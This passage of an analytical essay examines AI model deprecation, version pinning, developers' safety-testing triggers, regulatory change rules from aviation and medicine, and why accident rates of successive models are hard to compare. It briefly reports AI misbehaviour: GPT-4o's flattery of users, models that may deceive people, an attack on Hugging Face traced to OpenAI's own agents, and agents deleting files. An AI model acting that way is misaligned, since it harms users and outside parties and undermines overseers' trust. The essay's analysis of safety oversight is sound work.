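A model version can remain available longer on one service than on another. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that its coding assistant Copilot would drop Opus 4.6 on 1 September, after less than seven months, while Anthropic's own API will keep the model until at least February 2027. On 16 November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash for use by large organisations, more than five weeks after Google began rerouting other developers' requests to another model. Requests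 for "Gemini 3.7 Flash" could therefore go to two different models, depending on which Google service received them.

Schedules can also change at short notice. On 18 September, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. It announced the withdrawal of two of them 45 days later.

### What pinning does not hold still

Pinning a model version keeps its weights the same, but the model's answers also depend on the software that runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in that software degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

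The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic. The second corrupted the choice of words, so that Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions. The third came from a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

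Anthropic's tests did not show the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first fault began on 5 August, and the company started rolling out a fix on 4 September. A customer who tested only when changing versions would have missed all three faults, because the version had not changed. Customers who need steady behaviour therefore have to keep testing the pinned version.

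Providers can also change the settings that a request may use. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from the newest version of its API. A business that keeps its old model can still lose the setting when it updates the software that sends its requests. Filters, search tools and standing instructions can change too, and pinning a version doesn't stop users from growing careless or finding new tasks for the model.

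### The cost of staying and the cost of leaving

Some products depend on small details of a model's behaviour. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a developer explains that a company used a preview model as a strict criterion for decisions, so even minor changes in its answers put the whole system at risk. Google withdrew that preview from its service for individual developers in May 2026, 18 days after releasing the finished version. OpenAI advises against relying on previews for critical work unless the customer can switch to another model quickly.

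Pinning a version can protect a business from a bad update. A business that had pinned the November 2024 version of GPT-4o never received the April 2025 update that led the model to flatter users, but it also missed any later improvements to the weights. According to VentureBeat, one critic believes GPT-4o's training made it especially prone to flattering users and reinforcing delusions. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, but businesses can request the old versions until 14 January 2027.

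AI providers mostly have no equivalent of Firefox's Extended Support Release, which gets security fixes without new features. They can add a filter around an old model, but correcting its weights creates a new version that may also behave differently in ways unrelated to the fix.

Waiting also makes the eventual change larger. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to customers leaving GPT-4o, and Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 to those leaving Opus 4.5, a move that skips four Opus models. If something then goes wrong, any of the changes between the old model and the new one could be the cause. A customer who took every Opus update would have smaller problems to trace but would have to test five times.

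The recommended replacement for a model can change during the notice period. OpenAI first suggested GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it was suggesting GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer who had finished testing GPT-5.5 could still switch to it, since it remained available, but OpenAI no longer recommended it as the replacement.

Customers may lose some of their experience when a model is withdrawn. When OpenAI withdraws a version, it also withdraws the variants that customers have trained from it with their own data. It also scheduled its service for building and running tests to close on 30 November 2026, and directed customers to another tool. Tests carry over well only if the business keeps them somewhere it can still run them.

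Once a model is withdrawn, outsiders can count the negative flips between it and its replacement only if they saved its answers to the same cases. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for ongoing and comparative studies. It preserves the weights and hopes to make past models available again, which would partly solve this problem.

### Weights that users can keep

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as Google does with its Gemma models. A user with a copy can run it for as long as suitable hardware and software exist, and can decide when to change that hardware or software. A hospital that had spent a year learning how such a model fails could keep using it even if the developer stopped running it to free up computing capacity. The hospital would lose this advantage if it rented the model from a cloud company, which could withdraw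 it.

However, the developer can't correct or recall downloaded copies. An aviation regulator that finds a dangerous fault in an old aircraft can issue an airworthiness directive, requiring owners to repair it before they fly it again. Nobody can reliably enforce a similar repair to downloaded weights, because there is no complete record of who has them. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Downloadable weights therefore preserve service experience best for users who keep studying the model, while other users keep running it with its known faults.

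### When developers test again

Providers advise customers to test a new model before switching to it. OpenAI suggests running representative requests on the old and new models and comparing the answers, speed and cost. Google Cloud's shorter procedure, for customers who have run out of time, is to point the software at the new model, test the most important functions and release the update. These are recommendations, so a business in an unregulated field can skip them.

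The developers have also written safety frameworks that set out when they test their models for the ability to cause catastrophes, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. Some frameworks leave more to judgement than others.

Until early 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. That meant a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. Six months of accumulated improvements from further training and better prompting also triggered an assessment.

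The comparison was with the last fully assessed model, which matters because small updates add up. If each update raised effective compute by 20%, none would reach the fourfold limit relative to the version before it, but the eighth would have 4.3 times the effective compute of the starting model. A rule that compared each version only with the previous one could allow unlimited change without a full assessment.

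Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, relies more on regular reporting. Anthropic committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, to explaining how the analysis changes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every new frontier model that the company plans to release. It also covers smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable, and major new features or other changes in how people can use an existing model, if those changes make the earlier assessment inapplicable. The last category matters because a model can become more dangerous when it gets new tools, even if its weights stay the same.

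Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in further training. Later versions dropped those numbers and rely on early warning tests, with an alert level set low enough that a model should not become dangerous before the next round of tests. This works only if the company correctly predicts how fast its models will improve between rounds.

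None of these triggers is designed to catch ordinary mistakes. A new version that sometimes leaves a clause out of a contract summary would not need a new catastrophic-risk assessment for that reason, so customers mostly have to find such faults themselves.

### Relying on an earlier model's evidence

When Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it said in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that the change from Opus 4 was too small to require a comprehensive assessment, but it ran many of the tests anyway. This resembles how derivative aircraft are treated, where evidence from the predecessor counts because the change seems small.

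Anthropic used a different argument for Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In the system card, the company noted that it had already assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. If the stronger model could not cause a particular kind of catastrophe, the weaker one presumably couldn't either. This avoids the usual problem with reusing a safety case, because the earlier evidence comes from the more capable model.

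The argument is fairly strong for abilities if the tests cover every relevant one, since a generally weaker model can still be better at a particular task. It is much weaker for behaviour, because a less capable model may be more willing to deceive people or less able to recognise an attack. Anthropic therefore still had to test Opus 4.7 directly for such faults.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) also lets a developer do less new testing if it can show that a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has fully assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must not score meaningfully higher on tests of relevant abilities. Most replacements for a company's best model would fail that condition, because developers release them to be more capable.

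### Rules that grade changes

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and AI systems have all had to decide how much a product can change before it needs further approval.

| Rule | If the change is small or planned | If it is larger |
|---|---|---|
| US changed product rule for aircraft | The manufacturer can keep using the older safety requirements | The latest requirements apply to the affected parts; a very extensive change needs a new type certificate |
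| US rules for AI medical devices | No new application for a change made under an approved plan | A new application before the change reaches patients |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | No new assessment if the original one foresaw the change | A new assessment of whether the system meets the requirements |

Under the US changed product rule, a modified aircraft must generally meet the safety requirements in force when the manufacturer applies for approval of the change. The exceptions are broad. Older requirements may still apply where the change is not "significant", where it doesn't affect the part in question, or where meeting the new requirement would add little safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft doesn't keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certificate are no longer valid.

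Boeing had the 737 MAX certified as a derivative under a type certificate from 1967. After two of the aircraft crashed, an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), recommended revising the rule for derivatives so that authorities assess every change for its effect on the whole aircraft. The existing approach had made it easier to examine altered parts separately and miss how they worked together.

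That problem would be worse for an AI model, since retraining can affect any of its behaviour. If regulators applied the aircraft rule literally to AI models, a newly trained model would usually count as a significant change, and the exception for unaffected parts would cover little more than the filters and tools around it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test each one, and the benefits and risks it expects. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as the results pass the agreed tests. For example, a company could plan to retrain its stroke-detection program on scans from more hospitals, and to release the new version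 only if it misses no more strokes than the old one.

This is a good way to preserve carry-over, because the test and the pass mark are set before the manufacturer knows how the new version will perform. It suits a narrow program whose errors people can count. The FDA expects the planned changes to be specific and testable, and a plan to replace a language model with whatever its developer releases next is neither specific nor testable. A hospital supplier that depends on such a model may also get only 60 days' notice of its withdrawal, in which to test a replacement and, if necessary, seek approval.

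The EU AI Act has a similar concept, "substantial modification". For high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants, this means a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. An unforeseen change to the system's intended purpose also counts. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties.

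Replacing the language model inside a recruitment system could therefore require a new assessment, depending on whether the first one allowed for the change. The definition doesn't settle how specific a planned change must be. If a general statement that the model will be updated were enough, the requirement would have little effect.

These rules do not yet apply to most such systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Like the aircraft rule, this exemption gives companies a reason to keep an old design, or to describe a large change as a small one.

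### A wait before the next model

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, outlines legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

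As an experiment, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after it finishes training the model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. The company has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

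Such a wait could stop a model from passing an undiscovered flaw to its successor through the training code or data it writes, because people would have time to find the flaw first. But the wait starts when training ends, which may be before the public can use the model, so most of what people learn in that time would come from tests and internal use, not from wide service experience.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic does have an interest in the plan, since a large developer can afford compliance work more easily than a small one, but that doesn't show that the wait would fail to reduce risk.

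Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues, by contrast, that 14 days is far too short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude would need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability once AI is improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months if each wait delayed the next generation by its full length. The delay might be shorter, because the previous model could continue the research in the meantime.

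Past incidents suggest what a waiting period would catch. A 14-day wait might be enough for a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, although OpenAI noticed it only after a public release. A 60- to 90-day wait would have helped more with the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI traced to its own agents about two months after the first related activity. Neither wait would have covered the seven months Anthropic took to find its January 2026 security incident. Better monitoring could have shortened that delay without changing the release schedule.

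## Why new AI models differ from aircraft flying the same mission

Accident rates of successive AI models would be hard to compare even if the models were released far apart, because people often give a new model different work. By contrast, when an airline replaces an old 737 with a new one, the new aircraft usually flies the same routes between the same airports, under the same traffic rules and still with two pilots. If it then has more accidents per departure, the obvious possible causes are its design and its crews' inexperience. The idea of an accident hump depends on the assumption that the mission stays the same, since otherwise a high rate in the first years could come from more dangerous flying.

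People may give a new AI model longer or more consequential tasks than they gave the previous one, or supervise it less closely. Any of these changes can raise the number of accidents per task even if the new model makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose a model causes two accidents per million hours of work, measured by how long the work would take a person. If its average task is worth one hour, it causes two accidents per million tasks. Its successor causes one per million hours, but people now give it four-hour tasks, so it causes four per million tasks. The accident rate has halved per hour but doubled per task. The hourly rate is the fairer measure if the danger is spread evenly over a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a similar pattern for ordinary failures, in which an agent's chance of success halves with each additional fixed amount of work.

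Supervision matters because people catch mistakes before they do harm. If a model makes one serious mistake per 1,000 tasks and its users catch 99% of them, one task in 100,000 ends in harm. If the next model makes half as many mistakes but its users have relaxed and catch only 90%, five tasks in 100,000 end in harm.

Whether an error counts as an accident depends partly on its consequences. A wrong price in a draft email is a nuisance, but the same error in an email the model sends to a customer can cost money. A model that gains permission to send email could therefore have its first accidents without making any new kind of mistake.

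### A safer model with a worse record

A simple example shows how misleading the overall rate can be. The numbers are invented.

| | Easy tasks: share of work | Easy tasks: accidents per million | Hard tasks: share of work | Hard tasks: accidents per million | Overall accidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 1 | 10% | 20 | 2.9 |
| New model | 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 10 | 5.25 |

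The old model's overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, and the new one's is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.25. The new model has half the old model's rate on both kinds of task, yet its overall rate is 81% higher because hard tasks make up 50% of its use, compared with 10% for the old model. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The remedy is to apply both models' rates to the same mix of tasks. Public health researchers do this when they compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations.

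| Accidents per million tasks | With the old mix of tasks | With the new mix of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's rates | 2.9 | 10.5 |
| New model's rates | 1.45 | 5.25 |

Replacing the model halves the rate with either mix, and changing the mix multiplies the rate by about 3.6 with either model. Together, the two changes multiply the rate by 0.5 × 3.6, which is the observed 1.8-fold rise.

Only the comparison within a column shows the effect of replacing a model. The rise from 2.9 to 5.25 is still real, and it would matter to an insurer who pays for the accidents. But it doesn't account for the accident rate on the hard tasks before the model took them over. If people used to do those tasks with 15 accidents per million, giving them to a model with a rate of 10 made the work safer, even though the model's record got worse.

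When a new model improves on one kind of task and gets worse on another, whether it is safer depends on how much of each a user does, so no single figure is right for all users. Suppose the new model had 0.5 accidents per million easy tasks but 25 per million hard ones. It would be safer than the old model for anyone whose work is less than about 9% hard tasks, and more dangerous for everyone else. GPT-5 had something like this pattern against text and image attacks in the tests by Ford and colleagues.

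### Getting a fair comparison in practice

A developer needs to count accidents and measure use for each kind of task, and it should define those kinds before seeing the results. Otherwise it could keep redefining them until the new model looked good.

The mix of tasks can change even within a carefully defined category. "Programming tasks that would take a person four to eight hours" may be routine repairs one month and unfamiliar research code a few months later. A safer method is to randomly split the same pool of requests evenly between the two versions while both are available, with the same tools, permissions and human checks. Both versions should then get nearly the same mix of easy and hard requests.

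With the old mix in the example, a developer running such a trial would need about 70 accidents in total, or about 16 million tasks for each model, to detect the difference reliably. A popular chatbot could handle that many tasks within days, but a law firm never will, so it would have to count minor mistakes instead.

None of these methods works for tasks the old model never did, because the old model has no accident rate on them. For those tasks, the natural comparison is with the people or software that did the work before, much as Waymo compares its cars with human drivers.

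### How fast the possible work grows

METR's time horizons suggest how quickly new models could take on longer tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it would be expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon describes how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long the model works on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

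Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, which ranged from a second to 30 hours. They paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each one, and fitted the curve

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

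The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows by nearly half in 60 days, the average time between new versions of Opus.

Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than the models' 50% horizons. A factor of five gives a β of about 0.86 and the following chances of success.

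| Time the task takes a person | Model with a 1-hour horizon | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 74% |
| 27 hours | 6% | 50% |

Users who kept giving the newer model one-hour tasks would see failures fall from 50% to 6%. If they instead gave each model tasks at the limit of its horizon, they would see both models fail half the time and could conclude that nothing had improved. Most users probably do something in between.

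A new model also changes the sample of failures. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by an older model, GPT-4, and 32 by the newer o1. Giving up too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's, while repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's and 2 of o1's. But o1 completed more of the tasks, and the ones it still failed were harder, so we can't infer from these counts that it was more inclined to give up on any given task. Comparing the reported accidents of two model versions could mislead in the same way.

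The 27-fold rise is only approximate, partly because METR's mix of tasks has changed. In January 2026, METR expanded the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours (METR, 2026). In May it warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

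The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

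Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers may therefore expand models' autonomy fastest in work where mistakes are easy to notice, which would make at least some of the accidents easier to count.

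### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of work, with 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the brief and files the professional had, and trained evaluators compare the two results. The index is the percentage of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

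The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. On the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for scoring, that would be a rise from about 6 acceptable results to about 95.

The index measures improvement on the same projects, which is the AI equivalent of flying the old route. But it also shows why the work itself is likely to change. Hardly anyone had reason to give an agent a whole project when it failed 97% of the time. With a 41% success rate, it can be worth trying, although most of the results still won't be good enough. A client who starts using AI for whole projects could therefore see far more bad work from it after the improvement than before.

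Neither measure counts accidents. An agent can fail without hurting anyone, for example by delivering an ugly logo, or delete someone's files while completing its task. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that require dealing with other people, where some of the more consequential mistakes could happen.

### What people actually delegate

Time horizons and the index show what people could delegate to AI models. The best evidence of what they actually delegate comes from AI developers' staff, who are among the heaviest users.

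Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The figure weights tasks by the time they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it could be quite inaccurate, but even a large error would be unlikely to explain such a big increase. Anthropic launched several models between those two months, so comparing accident rates across versions would have meant comparing models doing quite different work.

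OpenAI's data are closer to a comparison by task type. Between March and October 2026, the share of delegated tasks that its agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so some of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from better agents. Sorting tasks by length wasn't enough to separate these two explanations.

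Total failures can rise even when the failure rate falls. For the longer tasks, the rate fell from 87% to 65%, so total failures rose if researchers delegated over a third more of these tasks. That seems likely, because the agents' running time increased elevenfold.

Each agent probably gets less attention too. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of their own, according to Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The figure for October was 5.7. If the two figures are comparable, a researcher who spent the whole day watching agents could have given each hour of agent work about 19 minutes in August and about 10 in October. People still supervise the agents, however. The Rundown AI reported in September that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in. People at OpenAI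 also set the research priorities and decide whether to release a model, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. He calculates that estimates based on METR's data put the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time 33 times higher than OpenAI's internal records do, and 41 times higher than Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gives his view some support, reporting that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on its own work and none met the standard it expects of employees.

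Naam is probably right that real work is messier than the benchmarks. But he is also comparing different sets of tasks, because METR chooses the tasks for its benchmark and OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. If the researchers give agents their hardest problems, the internal success rate will be low however good the model is. Either way, the benchmark is a poor guide to how much delegated work has changed. The internal records are a better guide, but they describe the staff of a few AI companies, and ordinary customers' use has probably changed more slowly.

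### Aircraft that changed the mission

In aviation, the mission has sometimes changed along with the aircraft. The first jets flew much higher and faster than the propeller aircraft they replaced. Flying higher put more strain on their cabins, which contributed to the Comet's fatigue failure. Some of the early jets' high accident rate therefore came from the new kind of flying, and the same may be true of Concorde. Comparing jets with propeller aircraft per departure would mix the effects of a new aircraft and a new mission, just as comparing a chatbot with an agent per task mixes the effects of a new model and a new kind of work.

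The US Air Force first used the Predator drone for surveillance and began arming it with missiles in 2001, so the mission changed while the aircraft type stayed the same. The Predator had roughly 14 major accidents per 100,000 flight hours over its first dozen years. The rate was about five from 2009 into the early 2010s, when the fleet had flown far more hours. So an accident rate can fall substantially as operators gain experience, even while they give the aircraft more to do.

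But the accident rate per flight hour also depends on how much time aircraft spend in each phase of flight. If every accident happened during landing, doubling the length of flights would halve the hourly rate without making any landing safer. The Predator's improvement is too large to dismiss, but the hourly rate alone can't show how much of it came from better equipment, more experienced crews or longer flights. To separate these, the Air Force would need rates for each phase of flight. An AI developer could count accidents per email sent or per file deleted as well as per hour of work.

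### Which comparison fits which use

Much AI use is closer to flying a regular airline route than to flying a new mission. A company that has a model summarise the same kind of contract every week, with the same person checking the result, can compare versions directly. Unlike an airline, which can never repeat a departure exactly, the company can run last year's contracts through both models and count the negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

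A new AI model has the same mission as the old one only while the checks on its work stay the same. If the reviewer starts reading only every tenth summary because the new model seems reliable, the mission has changed, even if the contracts being summarized are the same.

| Use of the new model | Suitable comparison | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The same routine task with the same checks | Old and new versions on the same cases | Users gradually check less |
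| Familiar tasks in a different mix | Accident rates for each kind of task, applied to one mix | Tasks get harder within a category |
| Longer versions of familiar tasks | Accidents per hour of equivalent human work, or per risky action | Long tasks contain dangers that short ones don't |
| Tasks the old version could not do | The people or software that did the work before | No earlier record to draw on |

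A company may need to treat the same model differently for different jobs. A bank might use a new model to sort customers' letters, as its predecessor did, and also to move money between accounts, which no earlier model was allowed to do. Years of sorted letters are good evidence about the sorting but hardly any about the transfers. For transfers, the bank would do better to treat the model as a new type, starting with small sums and having a person approve each one.
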